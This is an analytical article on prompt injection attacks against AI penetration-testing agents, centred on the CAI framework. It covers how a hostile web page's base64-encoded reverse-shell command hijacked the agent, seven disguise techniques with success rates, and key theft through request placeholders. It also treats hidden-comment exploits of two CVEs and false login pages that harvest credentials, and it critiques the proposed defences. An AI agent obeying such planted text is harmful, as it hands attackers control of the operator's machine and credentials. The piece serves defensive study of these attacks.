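# Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on prompt injection attacks against AI security agents

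## AI agents for penetration testing and how a target's text reaches them

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a language model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction from its operator. In August 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist at the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, and Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle showed that the attack works even against programs built to break into computers. Their paper, *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*, used CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source framework that Alias Robotics develops, as its test case. A web server under test could return a page whose text led CAI to give the server's owner control of the tester's machine. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning traced the weakness to the way language models process text and proposed four layers of defence.

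### From adviser to agent

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide the work into five phases: reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation, and a final phase that includes writing the report. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that manual testing can no longer keep up with how quickly companies change their online services, and they count 81 papers since 2023 on using language models for some or all of the work.

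Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote *PentestGPT* with nine others. The paper first appeared in August 2023 and was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. The team split 13 practice machines into 182 sub-tasks and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard what to do next. A researcher ran each suggested step and reported the result to the model. The models were good at reading the output of security tools and picking a sensible next command, but they lost track of earlier findings as the conversation grew. The resulting system, also called PentestGPT, keeps a written tree of open and finished tasks. It raised the sub-task completion rate by 58.6% over GPT-4 alone.

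In 2023, a person still ran the commands that the model suggested. A hostile instruction on a target's web page might have ended up in the model's advice, but someone would have had to carry it out.

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model's output normally goes straight to tools that run commands, search the web, edit code and open network tunnels, with no person in between. The team compared CAI with human participants on 54 capture-the-flag exercises (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden string). CAI's total time was about one eleventh of the total for the fastest human on each exercise, and it cost $109 against an estimated $17,218 of human labour. These totals somewhat overstate its advantage, because CAI was slower than the humans at three of the five difficulty levels, and three categories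 (reverse engineering, forensics and robotics) account for nearly nine-tenths of the human time. Still, a model needs little more than a command line to be a useful hacker. In a separate test, an agent whose only tool was a Linux command line solved 19 of 23 exercises when it ran on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How much supervision remains

The CAI paper is inconsistent about autonomy. One of its tables places CAI at the top of a four-level scale, with full automation, but its text calls fully autonomous systems premature and human intervention a "critical cornerstone" of the design. An operator can interrupt the agent at any moment with a keystroke.

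Two months later, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) addressed this in an essay, *Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy*, which borrows the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. PentestGPT is at Level 2, where the model plans and a human executes. At Level 3, a system can run whole attack sequences in well-defined situations. CAI is intended to reach Level 4, which covers the full job from planning to suggested repairs, with a human overseeing it. Level 5 needs no human, and in June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches knew of no system that had reached it.

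The essay's main example is XBOW, a commercial testing system that had topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where companies reward people for reporting flaws. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, yet their staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches considers a human to be in the loop whenever a person can veto the result. He wants humans there because AI tools raise false alarms, judging how serious a flaw is remains mostly manual work, and somebody has to be responsible for what happens to a dangerous discovery. He worries that buyers will take the word "autonomous" literally and stop supervising the tools.

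The essay warns that adversaries look for situations a tool's designers failed to foresee, but it does not include hijacking by the target among these reasons. The risk of hijacking affects what kind of supervision is needed. A person who reviews finished reports, as XBOW's staff did, sees a hostile command only after it has run. CAI's interrupt key allows earlier intervention, but only if somebody is watching at that moment and recognises the command as hostile.

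*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, early 2026) describes a reversal of roles in which the human goes from doing the work to operating the AI and then to supervising it. The third step, after PentestGPT and CAI, is a system that uses game theory to compute attack and defence strategies and feeds a summary to the agent. The paper calls human oversight of CAI, the cornerstone in 2025, "optional". It still holds that people should not yet delegate decisions to a machine in real incident response, and that supervisors will need to recognise when to step in even though they rarely do the work themselves.

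Some of the 2025 case for supervision rested on what models could not do, and that part quickly became outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. It struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. More skill doesn't obviously reduce the danger of hijacking, though, since an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its skill.

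### One harmless cycle

Suppose an operator asks an agent such as CAI to check a practice web server for outdated software. The framework adds the request to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. The context already contains standing instructions about the agent's role. The model outputs a command that requests the server's front page. A tool, which is an ordinary program, runs the command and collects the reply. The reply contains a few header lines, one of which gives the name and version of the server software, followed by the page itself.

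The framework adds the reply to the context. Because the context now contains an old version number, the model's next command will probably check for known flaws in that version. The tool runs the command, the framework adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model calls for no further action or the operator steps in.

The target's version number determined the agent's next step, so the target has already influenced the agent, although nothing has gone wrong. The demonstrations in the CAI paper work the same way. In one, the agent read the software version off an industrial robot and matched it to published flaws. In another, a text file on a practice machine pointed the reader to a script "for more clues", and CAI followed the clues to a scrambled password, which it then cracked. That was the right way to solve the puzzle, and an agent that ignored suggestions found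 on its target would be worse at penetration testing.

### Why a security agent is unusually exposed

Many AI assistants read text from strangers. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers had built a web page that could extract private conversations from Meta's personal assistant, Muse, without triggering a request for approval. This was a laboratory demonstration, but Muse also stores credentials for its users' other accounts, and the same attack could be extended to reach them.

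A penetration-testing agent is more exposed to prompt injection than Muse. A shopping assistant could in principle read only sites that its maker trusts, but a penetration tester has to read its target, which may belong to an adversary because people sometimes want to test suspicious servers. The agent is also told to act on what it reads. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning describe a CAI agent with the instruction to "automatically exploit if possible". A page that announces a flaw and explains how to trigger it looks like the kind of vulnerability such an agent is meant to find and exploit.

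The agent's command line runs on the tester's side, so a harmful command does its damage there unless the operator has isolated the agent. The agent's settings can also include secret keys for paid model services. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out that an attacker could run a honeypot, a decoy system that waits for visitors, and collect keys from many security teams as their agents connect. CAI has more than 50,000 users, according to the 2026 paper. That is the developers' own figure (fifteen of the paper's seventeen authors list Alias Robotics as their affiliation), but even a fraction of that number would make a honeypot worth setting up.

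Agents other than CAI have the same exposure, even when they aren't attacking live servers. In 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's command-line coding agents that works when people use them to look for flaws in software. The user only has to ask the agent to assess somebody else's open-source library. Text in the library then causes the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

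### Prompt injection and the attacks it resembles

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard example, in which a user tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and the model then reveals the hidden instructions its developer wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, a file or a server's reply, and the model reads them while doing its task. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes this as a side channel through the agent's tools that can bypass the filters developers put on what users type. The attack on CAI is an indirect prompt injection.

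People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its safety training would normally make it refuse. *Breaking to Build* (2025) defines jailbreaking as the use of prompts, found by trial and error, that bypass this training. An attacker can combine the two, but a jailbreak usually comes from the user, whereas an indirect injection works against the user. The injection also may not need to overcome any refusal, because a security agent is built to run commands against a target. The attacker only has to change which command it runs and for whose benefit.

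Command injection is an older flaw that doesn't require a language model. It occurs when a program pastes outside text into a system command without checking it, and the computer runs part of that text as a separate command. For example, if a form asks for a file name, someone can enter one with a second command attached. A notice from the security company Positive Technologies (2026) describes a file-search tool in CAI that passed unchecked text into a system command. An attacker can combine prompt injection with command injection, because such a tool also doesn't check text it receives from a hijacked model.

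Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning prefer a third comparison, with cross-site scripting (XSS). If a news site displays readers' comments exactly as written, an attacker can post a comment that contains a small program. Every later reader's browser receives the program as part of the page and runs it instead of displaying it as text. The program might send the attacker the token that keeps the reader logged in. When their AI suspects an XSS flaw, XBOW's makers have an automated browser load the page to check whether the planted text runs. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, distinguishes the two attacks by their targets, which are the browser in XSS and the model with its tools in prompt injection.

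### Where the idea came from

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning credit Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro with first identifying prompt injection, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2022. This is debatable, since the programmer Simon Willison had published a post called "Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3" in September of that year. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*, on using indirect prompt injection to attack real applications built on language models.

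*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) proposes prompt injection as a defence against attacks carried out by language models. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, also from before 2025, placed its defensive text in the greeting that a remote-login service sends to anyone who connects, where an attacking agent's network scan would pick it up. The same mechanism later worked against CAI, where the injected text was an attack on the agent's users rather than a defence. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning present their work as the first systematic evaluation of prompt injection in security agents, but that claim should be read narrowly given these two papers. They add a detailed case of attacks on a widely used tool, from the point of view of the people who run it.

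Rynning, who works for Oracle in Norway, found that text from a target could hijack CAI and told its developers before the flaw became public, a practice known as responsible disclosure. The developers built further attacks and a set of defences, then published the results in a paper with Rynning as co-author. The company that makes CAI therefore measured how well its own fix worked. A second version of the paper adds Ameer Pornillos as an author.

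## How a test target took control of CAI

To attack CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built a hostile server, a short Python program that returns a stored web page to any visitor. All the harm comes from the wording of the page. In their demonstration, an operator asks CAI to examine this server.

### The four stages

CAI first contacts the server and gets an ordinary reply with nothing hostile in it, so the agent continues its usual reconnaissance.

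In the second stage, the server returns a page containing a planted instruction to run a command. Part of the command is in base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Decoding base64 requires no key, and language models can often do it without help. The framework adds the page to the model's context as usual.

CAI then treats the encoded instruction as evidence that the server has a vulnerability. This is an understandable guess, since practice targets often contain encoded text that a tester is supposed to decode. But CAI misses that the planted command would run on the tester's own machine, whereas a tester exploits a flaw in a server by sending it something that makes the server run a command.

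In the fourth stage, CAI prepares to run the command, which would open a reverse shell. This is a connection from the tester's machine to the attacker's that gives the attacker control of the tester's command line. The attacker could then do anything the agent has permission to do. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic wouldn't stop the connection, because it starts from the tester's side.

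Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning stopped execution at this point, so their demonstration shows only an attempted attack. Alias Robotics' *Prompt Injection Mitigation for CAI*, a page of the tool's documentation, explains how to complete it. CAI's development environment includes a hostile server with an adapted version of the planted text. A developer who starts the server, opens a listening program and asks CAI to check the server gets a working reverse shell. This evidence is useful because other people can repeat the test. But the server and the agent share a private network, so the test doesn't show whether a company's firewall would have blocked the outgoing connection.

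### Why CAI obeyed

The most surprising of the four things that helped the attacker was a label marking the server's reply as data. It should have discouraged the model from following instructions in the reply, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think it made the text seem more trustworthy. That is possible, perhaps because the label looks like official output from one of CAI's own tools. However, their attack categories differ in how they deliver the command, and none compares labelled with unlabelled text, so the explanation remains a guess. It is also awkward for them, because their proposed defence includes a label of this kind.

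The base64 encoding also helped the attack, because a simple filter that looks for suspicious words won't find them in the encoded text, while the model can still decode it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attribute the model's ability to decode base64 to the same abilities that let it process typos, abbreviations and several languages in one document.

The planted text was also addressed to the system rather than a human visitor. A sentence on a web page can imitate the tone of the agent's standing instructions, so the model has to infer who is giving the order from the wording and the surrounding labels.

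Finally, the planted text fitted the operator's request to exploit any weakness that CAI found. An operator watching the screen would have seen the agent announce a promising discovery, as it would in a successful test.

### Stealing keys without taking control

A second kind of attack steals the operator's access keys without otherwise affecting the machine. Tools like CAI commonly keep these keys in environment variables, which are named settings that any program started from the same command line can read. The attacker plants text asking the agent to send the server another web request containing a placeholder. Before the request leaves, the operator's command line replaces the placeholder with the actual settings. The attacker then reads the keys in the server's request log.

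This is harder to spot than a reverse shell because a penetration test of a website consists largely of web requests to that website. A firewall can't block those requests without ending the test. A stolen key also keeps working after the session ends. Until its owner cancels it, the attacker can use it from any computer to run language models at the owner's expense.

### Seven ways to deliver the command

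Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning sort their attacks into seven categories. The simplest is direct execution, in which the planted text gets the agent to run the command directly. Encoding attacks write the command in base64 or a similar scheme. Variable indirection breaks the command into named pieces that the command line puts back together, so the complete command never appears in the text. Deferred scripts have the agent write a program to disk and run it afterwards, which avoids checks on individual commands.

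Lookalike-character attacks replace ordinary letters with nearly identical ones from elsewhere in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems. In the Python category, the agent launches the command through Python code, which gets around restrictions on the command line. The last category hides instructions in comments and documentation, which a computer skips when it runs a program but a language model still reads.

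The experiment used 14 variants of these attacks and tried each of them ten times.

| Category | Variants | Successes | Rate | Reported time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 2 | 20/20 | 100% | under 10 s |
| Encoding | 4 | 39/40 | 97.5% | under 20 s |
| Variable indirection | 2 | 19/20 | 95% | under 18 s |
| Deferred scripts | 2 | 18/20 | 90% | under 30 s |
| Lookalike characters | 2 | 17/20 | 85% | under 25 s |
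| Python subprocess | 1 | 8/10 | 80% | under 22 s |
| Comments | 1 | 7/10 | 70% | under 15 s |
| All | 14 | 128/140 | 91.4% | under 20.1 s |

The direct attack always worked, while the more indirect ones occasionally failed. That makes sense if most of the disguises exist to get a command past a filter. They give the agent more chances to misread something, which an attacker accepts in exchange for being harder to detect. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report no successful attacks with the new guardrails on.

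The differences between categories are less certain than they appear from the percentages. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, and only one attempt separates the comment attack from the Python attack. The overall rate also depends on the mix of variants. Encoding attacks, which rarely failed, make up four of the 14 variants. If each category counted equally, the average would be 88.2%. The paper calls the encoding category "multi-layer encoding", but each of the four variants it lists uses a single scheme (base64, base32, hexadecimal or a simple letter-shifting cipher), so the results provide little evidence about commands wrapped in several layers.

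### How far to trust the numbers

The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of 100%, which appears to contradict the 91.4%. The higher figure counts variants instead of attempts, and means that each of the 14 variants worked at least once. This is a weak test, since a variant that failed nine times out of ten would have passed. The category totals support the stronger claim that every variant worked at least seven times in ten, even if all the failures in a category fell on one variant.

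The mean time to compromise, which Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning give as 20.1 seconds, is more doubtful because their table contains only upper limits. Assigning every successful attack the upper limit for its category gives a total of 2,568 seconds, an average of 20.1 seconds across the 128 successes. This suggests that they calculated the mean from the limits and not from individual timings, in which case the true mean must be lower. The text also describes the 20 seconds for encoding attacks and the 30 seconds for deferred scripts as averages, while the table gives them as limits. Either way, an operator would have roughly half a minute at most to notice the attack and press the interrupt key.

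It's also unclear what the experiment counted as a success. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested agents with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing a malicious one. NIST considers the agent hijacked if it completes the malicious task. By that standard, an agent that tries to run a command and is stopped, as in the four-stage demonstration, wouldn't count as hijacked. The phrase "time to compromise" implies that the commands in the 140 attempts did run, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning don't give a criterion. Even a blocked attempt to run a command is a reason to trust an agent less, but the definition matters a lot when comparing CAI's 91.4% with another agent's rate.

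More seriously, the paper contradicts itself about whether CAI had guardrails during the tests. The results table describes the systems as unprotected, but another passage says that earlier guardrails were active. Either is possible, because a setting turns CAI's guardrails on or off. If they were off, the disguised attacks had no filter to get past, and their success shows only that the agent could understand and follow them. If some were on, the disguises got past a real defence, though an older one. That would make the attacks more impressive, and it would mean that the later guardrails improved on an existing defence rather than on none.

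### One agent and an unnamed model

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning write about "all unprotected AI security agents tested" and give the number 140, but that number counts attempts, all of them against CAI. To show that the problem is wider, they list ten techniques that other researchers had reported, several of them in coding assistants from companies such as Amazon and Google, and rate how dangerous each would be for CAI. These reports make it unlikely that CAI's developers were uniquely careless. But coding assistants do different work from a penetration tester, and the list includes no success rates to compare with CAI's.

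Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, describes context bombing, in which defenders plant text that an attacking agent's model has been trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. The model then stops following its existing commands. This is further evidence that text on a target can change what a security agent does, although making an agent quit is easier than making it work for someone else.

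The text of the paper doesn't name the language model CAI was using. This is a serious omission because the model chooses the commands, and there is no reason to expect every model CAI works with to respond to a planted instruction in the same way. According to Alias Robotics' *Available Models*, CAI works with more than 300 models, including commercial ones from Anthropic and OpenAI and smaller ones that run on the user's own computer.

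Alias Robotics' *CAI PRO*, a sales page for the paid edition, cites the prompt injection paper as evidence that the company's own model, alias1, stays secure when it processes hostile input. This might mean that the tests used alias1, but a sales page is weak evidence of that, and the company may be crediting its flagship product with the benefit of the guardrails.

Which model the tests used affects how to read the results. Alias Robotics advertises alias1 as having "zero refusals" for authorised security testing. A model trained never to refuse an offensive command may be less likely than other models to flag a suspicious one. If the tests used alias1, its training could account for part of the 91.4% figure. If they used a general-purpose model, the result would apply more directly to agents built by other companies. Without the model's name, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or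 find out whether newer models do better.

The 140 attempts still show that CAI, as its developers ran it in 2025, could be hijacked repeatedly and by several different routes. An attacker doesn't need to know the exact success rate, and even a low one can be enough. If other agents each followed planted instructions only one time in ten, a honeypot visited by 50 of them would still have a better than 99% chance of hijacking at least one, provided the visits were independent.

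## The proposed defences and the flaws found later in CAI

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning responded to the attacks with four layers of defence. A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits the damage that a hijacked agent can do, and three sets of checks are meant to stop the hijacking. No attack succeeded against the four layers in the team's tests. Since then, two security advisories and a conference talk have described ways of turning a testing agent against its operator, which those tests didn't cover.

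### The four layers

CAI's sandbox is a container, which behaves much like a separate computer and comes with testing tools. CAI runs its commands in a container if the operator selects one. An attacker who gets a reverse shell then ends up in the container, which the operator can throw away. But the sandbox doesn't make the agent less likely to follow planted text. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn in a footnote that a flaw in the container software or the operating system could let an attacker escape.

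A container can't protect an agent's access key from theft if the key is stored inside it. This was apparently the case in the key-stealing demonstration, where the settings that reached the attacker's log included one that marks a development container. A safer arrangement keeps the agent and its keys outside the container and runs only the commands inside it. According to Alias Robotics' *Environment Variables Reference*, CAI can work this way, but it does so automatically only for capture-the-flag exercises. Otherwise, including when CAI is used on real servers, commands run on the operator's own machine until the operator selects a container.

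The second layer screens what the agent downloads. When CAI fetches a page with either of two common download programs, its command-line tool checks the page for signs of injection before passing it to the model, and returns an error if it finds any. The only pattern that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning spell out combines a phrase from their own attack pages with a piece of command-line syntax. An attacker could get past that pattern by rewording the phrase.

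The tool also wraps external content in a label that marks it as data only, much like the one that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had blamed for helping the attack. They don't explain why the new wording should work better or test it separately. Two of the attack pages they print begin with a forged copy of the old label's closing line, so everything after it appears to be outside the quoted data. CAI's source code is public, so an attacker could forge the new label too, unless it contained a random code that changed each time.

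The third layer, aimed at deferred scripts, stops the agent from saving a script that decodes base64 text and runs the result. But in the paper's own example, a hijacked agent wrote an ordinary Python program, with error handling and no base64, that opened a reverse shell. A rule about base64 wouldn't catch this program, so another layer has to catch it.

The fourth layer checks the model's input and output. The input checks use patterns to find phrases such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, and a second language model to examine more sophisticated attempts. The output checks block web requests that would carry the operator's settings. According to Alias Robotics, they also block commands that would delete the file system or open a connection to an attacker, and they decode base64 text to inspect it. Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, the project's front page, also lists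 a check for lookalike characters.

Output checks have the advantage of examining the command itself, however the attacker phrased the request for it. The second model is more flexible than a list of phrases, but it also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can write instructions for it too.

The guardrails don't cover all of CAI. Alias Robotics lists three agents with guardrails (for capture-the-flag exercises, bug bounties and simulated attacks) and two protected tools, the general command line and web search. It is also unclear whether the guardrails are on by default. The reference page for CAI's settings says they are off, while a copy of the project's front page says they are on. The two pages may describe different versions, but an operator who hasn't checked the setting shouldn't assume that the guardrails are working.

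### Zero successes in 140 attempts

With the guardrails on, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning recorded no successful attacks in 140 attempts. The guardrails added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds, used 47.2 MB of memory and raised processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%. This overhead is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each reply from its model.

The average delay of 12.3 milliseconds suggests that patterns alone handled most of the checks. A call to a language model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds. If it takes half a second, that average allows for at most about one call in every 40 checks. This fits the description by Alias Robotics, in which patterns run first and the second model runs only when needed. The zero is therefore probably due mostly to the patterns, and the team that wrote them also had access to the 14 attack variants.

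The absence of successful attacks also doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If each attempt independently has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of no successes in 140 attempts is (1 − *p*)^140, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.1%. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 2.1%. If the true rate were 2%, an agent that visited 50 hostile pages would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of being hijacked at least once.

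The attempts are probably not independent, because a pattern that matches a page once will match it every time. Ten attempts with the same page are therefore close to one test. If each variant counts only once, the chance that all 14 fail is (1 − *p*)^14, where *p* is the chance that a single variant gets through. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 19%, so the results are compatible with a 19% chance that a new variant of the same general kind would get through.

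Both bounds apply only if future attacks resemble the 14 variants, so they don't cover adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. In *GuardFall* (2026), Ben Simon found that attackers could exploit the command-line access of ten of eleven popular open-source agents.

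The paper's introduction also claims a delay under 12 milliseconds and a false positive rate below 0.1%. The measured delay was slightly longer, and the results describe no test of false positives. To support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the team would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless pages without a false alarm.

False alarms are a serious problem for this kind of agent, because a penetration tester handles suspicious-looking text all day. The words that Alias Robotics's patterns match include "execute" and "run", which appear in almost any software manual. Testers also routinely decode base64, and they often get a vulnerable server to open a reverse shell to them, so a rule against reverse shells has to distinguish the tester's from the attacker's. The company still lists an allowlist for legitimate security testing as a future improvement. Without one, frequent false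 alarms would give operators a reason to turn the guardrails off.

### Two flaws in CAI's tools

In December 2025 and January 2026, advisories described two flaws that let a hostile page run commands on the tester's machine. Each has a severity score of 9.7 out of 10 and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly reported software flaw.

CVE-2025-67511 is a flaw in a tool that logs in to other computers over SSH, a protocol for using a command line remotely. The model supplies a host, port, user name, password and command, and the tool pastes all five into a system command. According to OSV's *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) vulnerable to Command Injection in run_ssh_command_with_credentials Agent tool*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the tool neutralised special characters in the password and command but not in the host, port or user name.

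Edoardo Ottavianelli, who found the flaw, put false login details in a hidden comment on a web page, worded like a developer's reminder to change them. The user name and password each contained a hidden, harmless command to create a file. CAI found the details and tried to log in, as a human tester might. The CAI user's command line then ran the command in the user name and created its file, but the file from the password did not appear. Checkmarx's *Cybersecurity AI agent is Vulnerable to Command Injection (CVE-2025-67511)*, a security company's account of the flaw, suggests that the protection for the password is also weak, but the missing file is evidence against that.

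CVE-2026-25130 is the command injection flaw in CAI's file-search tool. The tool passes options to the search program without checking them, and one of those options makes the program run other programs. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-303* (2026), CAI ran the tool without human approval because it treated file search as safe. This exemption depended only on the program's name, regardless of what its options could do.

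The demonstration of this flaw also used a hidden comment, which directed the agent to use the file-search tool instead of CAI's general command-line tool. The advisory gives no reason for this choice. But the general tool is the one Alias Robotics had added command checks to, so an attacker who had read the documentation would have made the same choice.

Neither advisory records whether the guardrails were on. The login demonstration used a defensive agent, which isn't one of the three that Alias Robotics lists as having guardrails. Both hidden comments contained command-line syntax that an input check might have caught, so the flaws don't prove that the guardrails would have failed. But they show a gap in the earlier evaluation, because the paper describes no attack through either tool.

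These flaws are much easier to fix than prompt injection. A program can pass each value to the operating system separately, so no part of a user name can become a command. For the search tool, the developers also have to restrict which options the model may use.

The repairs still reached users slowly. Checkmarx knew of no patch for the login flaw when it published its account, although GCVE (2025), another database of flaws, lists a change to CAI's code as the patch. OSV lists 0.5.9 as the last affected version, so version 0.5.10, released on 19 December 2025, should contain the repair, but it still has the file-search flaw.

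GCVE's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) points to a fix for the search tool in the source code. But pepy.tech's *cai-framework*, which tracks downloads from Python's public package index, still lists 0.5.10 as the latest version there, so anyone who installs CAI from that index gets a version with a known critical flaw. About 30% of the quarter's downloads were of older versions, which have both flaws. The announcements of later releases, including Alias Robotics' *CAI v1.0* and *CAI v1.0.5*, mention neither flaw, so users can't tell from them whether the new versions include the fixes.

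### False facts without instructions

Ottavianelli's page combined a false fact with a hidden command, but the security researcher Markus Vervier argues that a false fact alone can be enough. *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters* (Vervier, 2026) describes an attack on single sign-on. An application with single sign-on sends users to a separate login service, often at a different web address, and an agent testing the application has to go there too.

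The attacker posts a comment, a support ticket or a software bug report that mentions a login service at an address the attacker controls. The agent finds the post during reconnaissance and tries the service with the credentials its operator supplied. The fake service records them and returns a plausible error, such as an expired password, which encourages the agent to try other credentials. *Counteroffensive AI*, the TROOPERS conference's abstract for the talk, outlines a demonstration in which the agent gives up a user's password, then an application's secret key, then a one-time login code.

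An attacker could plant such posts once on 10,000 sites, then collect credentials for months as the sites' owners ran their tests. A code in each false address would identify the site the credentials came from.

Vervier maintains that this isn't prompt injection. That is partly a matter of definition, since some of the planted posts imitate helpdesk notices, and a notice about a new login page is close to an instruction to use it. The distinction matters for CAI's defences because there is no hidden command for a filter to find. Labelling the page as data doesn't help either, because the agent is already using it as data and the data is false. Vervier gives no success rates and names no products, so it is hard to say how often the attack would work on real agents.

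Vervier also rejects the obvious remedies. A list of approved login services would exclude companies that run their own, and no prompt can enable a model to verify who owns an address. Human confirmation would work but, in Vervier's view, defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. That objection seems too quick, because a company that orders a test usually knows which login services it uses and can name them at the start. Occasionally confirming an unfamiliar address is also a small burden compared with losing a password. Vervier advises companies to create accounts only for the test and change their credentials immediately afterwards, which makes stolen ones less valuable.

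### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that outside text can't choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. Planted text can therefore corrupt a value but can't add a step. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and refuses any step that breaks a policy. For example, a policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

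This works well when the request determines the steps. A model asked to send a document to everyone who attended a meeting can write the whole program before anything reads the minutes. In a penetration test, each step depends on the target's last reply, and nobody could write a program that covers every possible reply. If the planning model reads each reply and revises its plan, the target can influence the steps again. The software could pass the model only narrow facts, such as a version number, but that would leave out the unexpected clues that often lead a tester to a flaw.

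CaMeL's policies could still be useful. A rule that the operator's credentials may go only to addresses the operator has named would stop Vervier's attack, whatever the planted post contained. It wouldn't stop Ottavianelli's, because the credentials in that attack came from the target, and trying them is a normal part of the job.

CAI now relies more on human approval. According to Alias Robotics' *CAI v1.0.4*, released in April 2026, the agent's standing instructions tell the model to treat outside content as data and to ask the user before acting on any instructions in it. This brings back the idea behind the label as a rule in the prompt. But the model only asks if it recognises planted text as an instruction, and in the original attack it mistook an instruction for a vulnerability. Operators can also relax the rule.

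Human approval of commands is more dependable when ordinary software enforces it, because the software will stop a command whether or not the model flags it as suspicious. Users still have to leave approval on and read what they approve. Checkmarx thinks many users will have disabled it, and points out that attackers can mislead the person approving a command.

Isolation depends less on anyone noticing the attack. Checkmarx recommends a hardened container and an account with few privileges. If the container were also disposable, held no keys and could connect only to the target, a reverse shell would give the target's owner little beyond control of the container. The network restriction alone wouldn't have blocked the reverse shell in the original demonstration, because the shell connected back to the machine that served the page.

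This protection is weaker when the attacker doesn't own the target. Suppose a stranger plants text in the comments on a company's website, and the company tests that site from inside its own network. The agent needs access to the company's systems to do its work, and the stranger wants to reach those same systems.

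## Is the weakness built into language models?

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that AI security agents are fundamentally unsafe in hostile settings without comprehensive defences. They hijacked CAI in 91.4% of attempts, but they argue that the weakness affects every agent built on transformers, the design behind most current language models. They predict that it will take as long to deal with as XSS has, and say that the economics favour attackers.

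### What the attention formula shows

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. A transformer updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention determines how much each token's list draws on the others. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q contains a query for each token, K contains a key for each token, and V contains the information that each token can pass on. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well the two match. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

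Suppose the operator's text has a score of 2 and some injected text has a score of 3. Their weights are e²/(e² + e³) and e³/(e² + e³), or 27% and 73%, so the injected text has more influence. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning are right that the formula doesn't take into account who wrote each text.

But the scores depend on numbers the model learned in training, which it uses to calculate queries and keys. A token's representation can also include information about where the token came from. If training lowered the second score to 0, the weights would be 88% and 12%. The formula therefore allows a model to learn a boundary between trusted and untrusted text, but doesn't guarantee one.

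A learned boundary would still be weaker than the boundaries in ordinary software, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a finite score. Engineers can force a zero by setting a score to minus infinity, and routinely do this to keep a token from drawing on the tokens after it. They could cut off the target's text the same way, but then the agent couldn't read its target.

The example also simplifies what a boundary would have to do. An agent analysing a hostile page should give it a lot of weight. The difficulty is getting the model to use the page as evidence without obeying instructions in it, and a single attention weight can't show which the model is doing.

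The experiments on CAI don't show whether the weakness is built into language models. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that success with so many encodings proves the flaw is inherent, but a model whose only problem was bad training would fail in the same way. Examining a model's internals, or comparing models that share a design but differ in their training, would give better evidence.

### How models tell who is speaking

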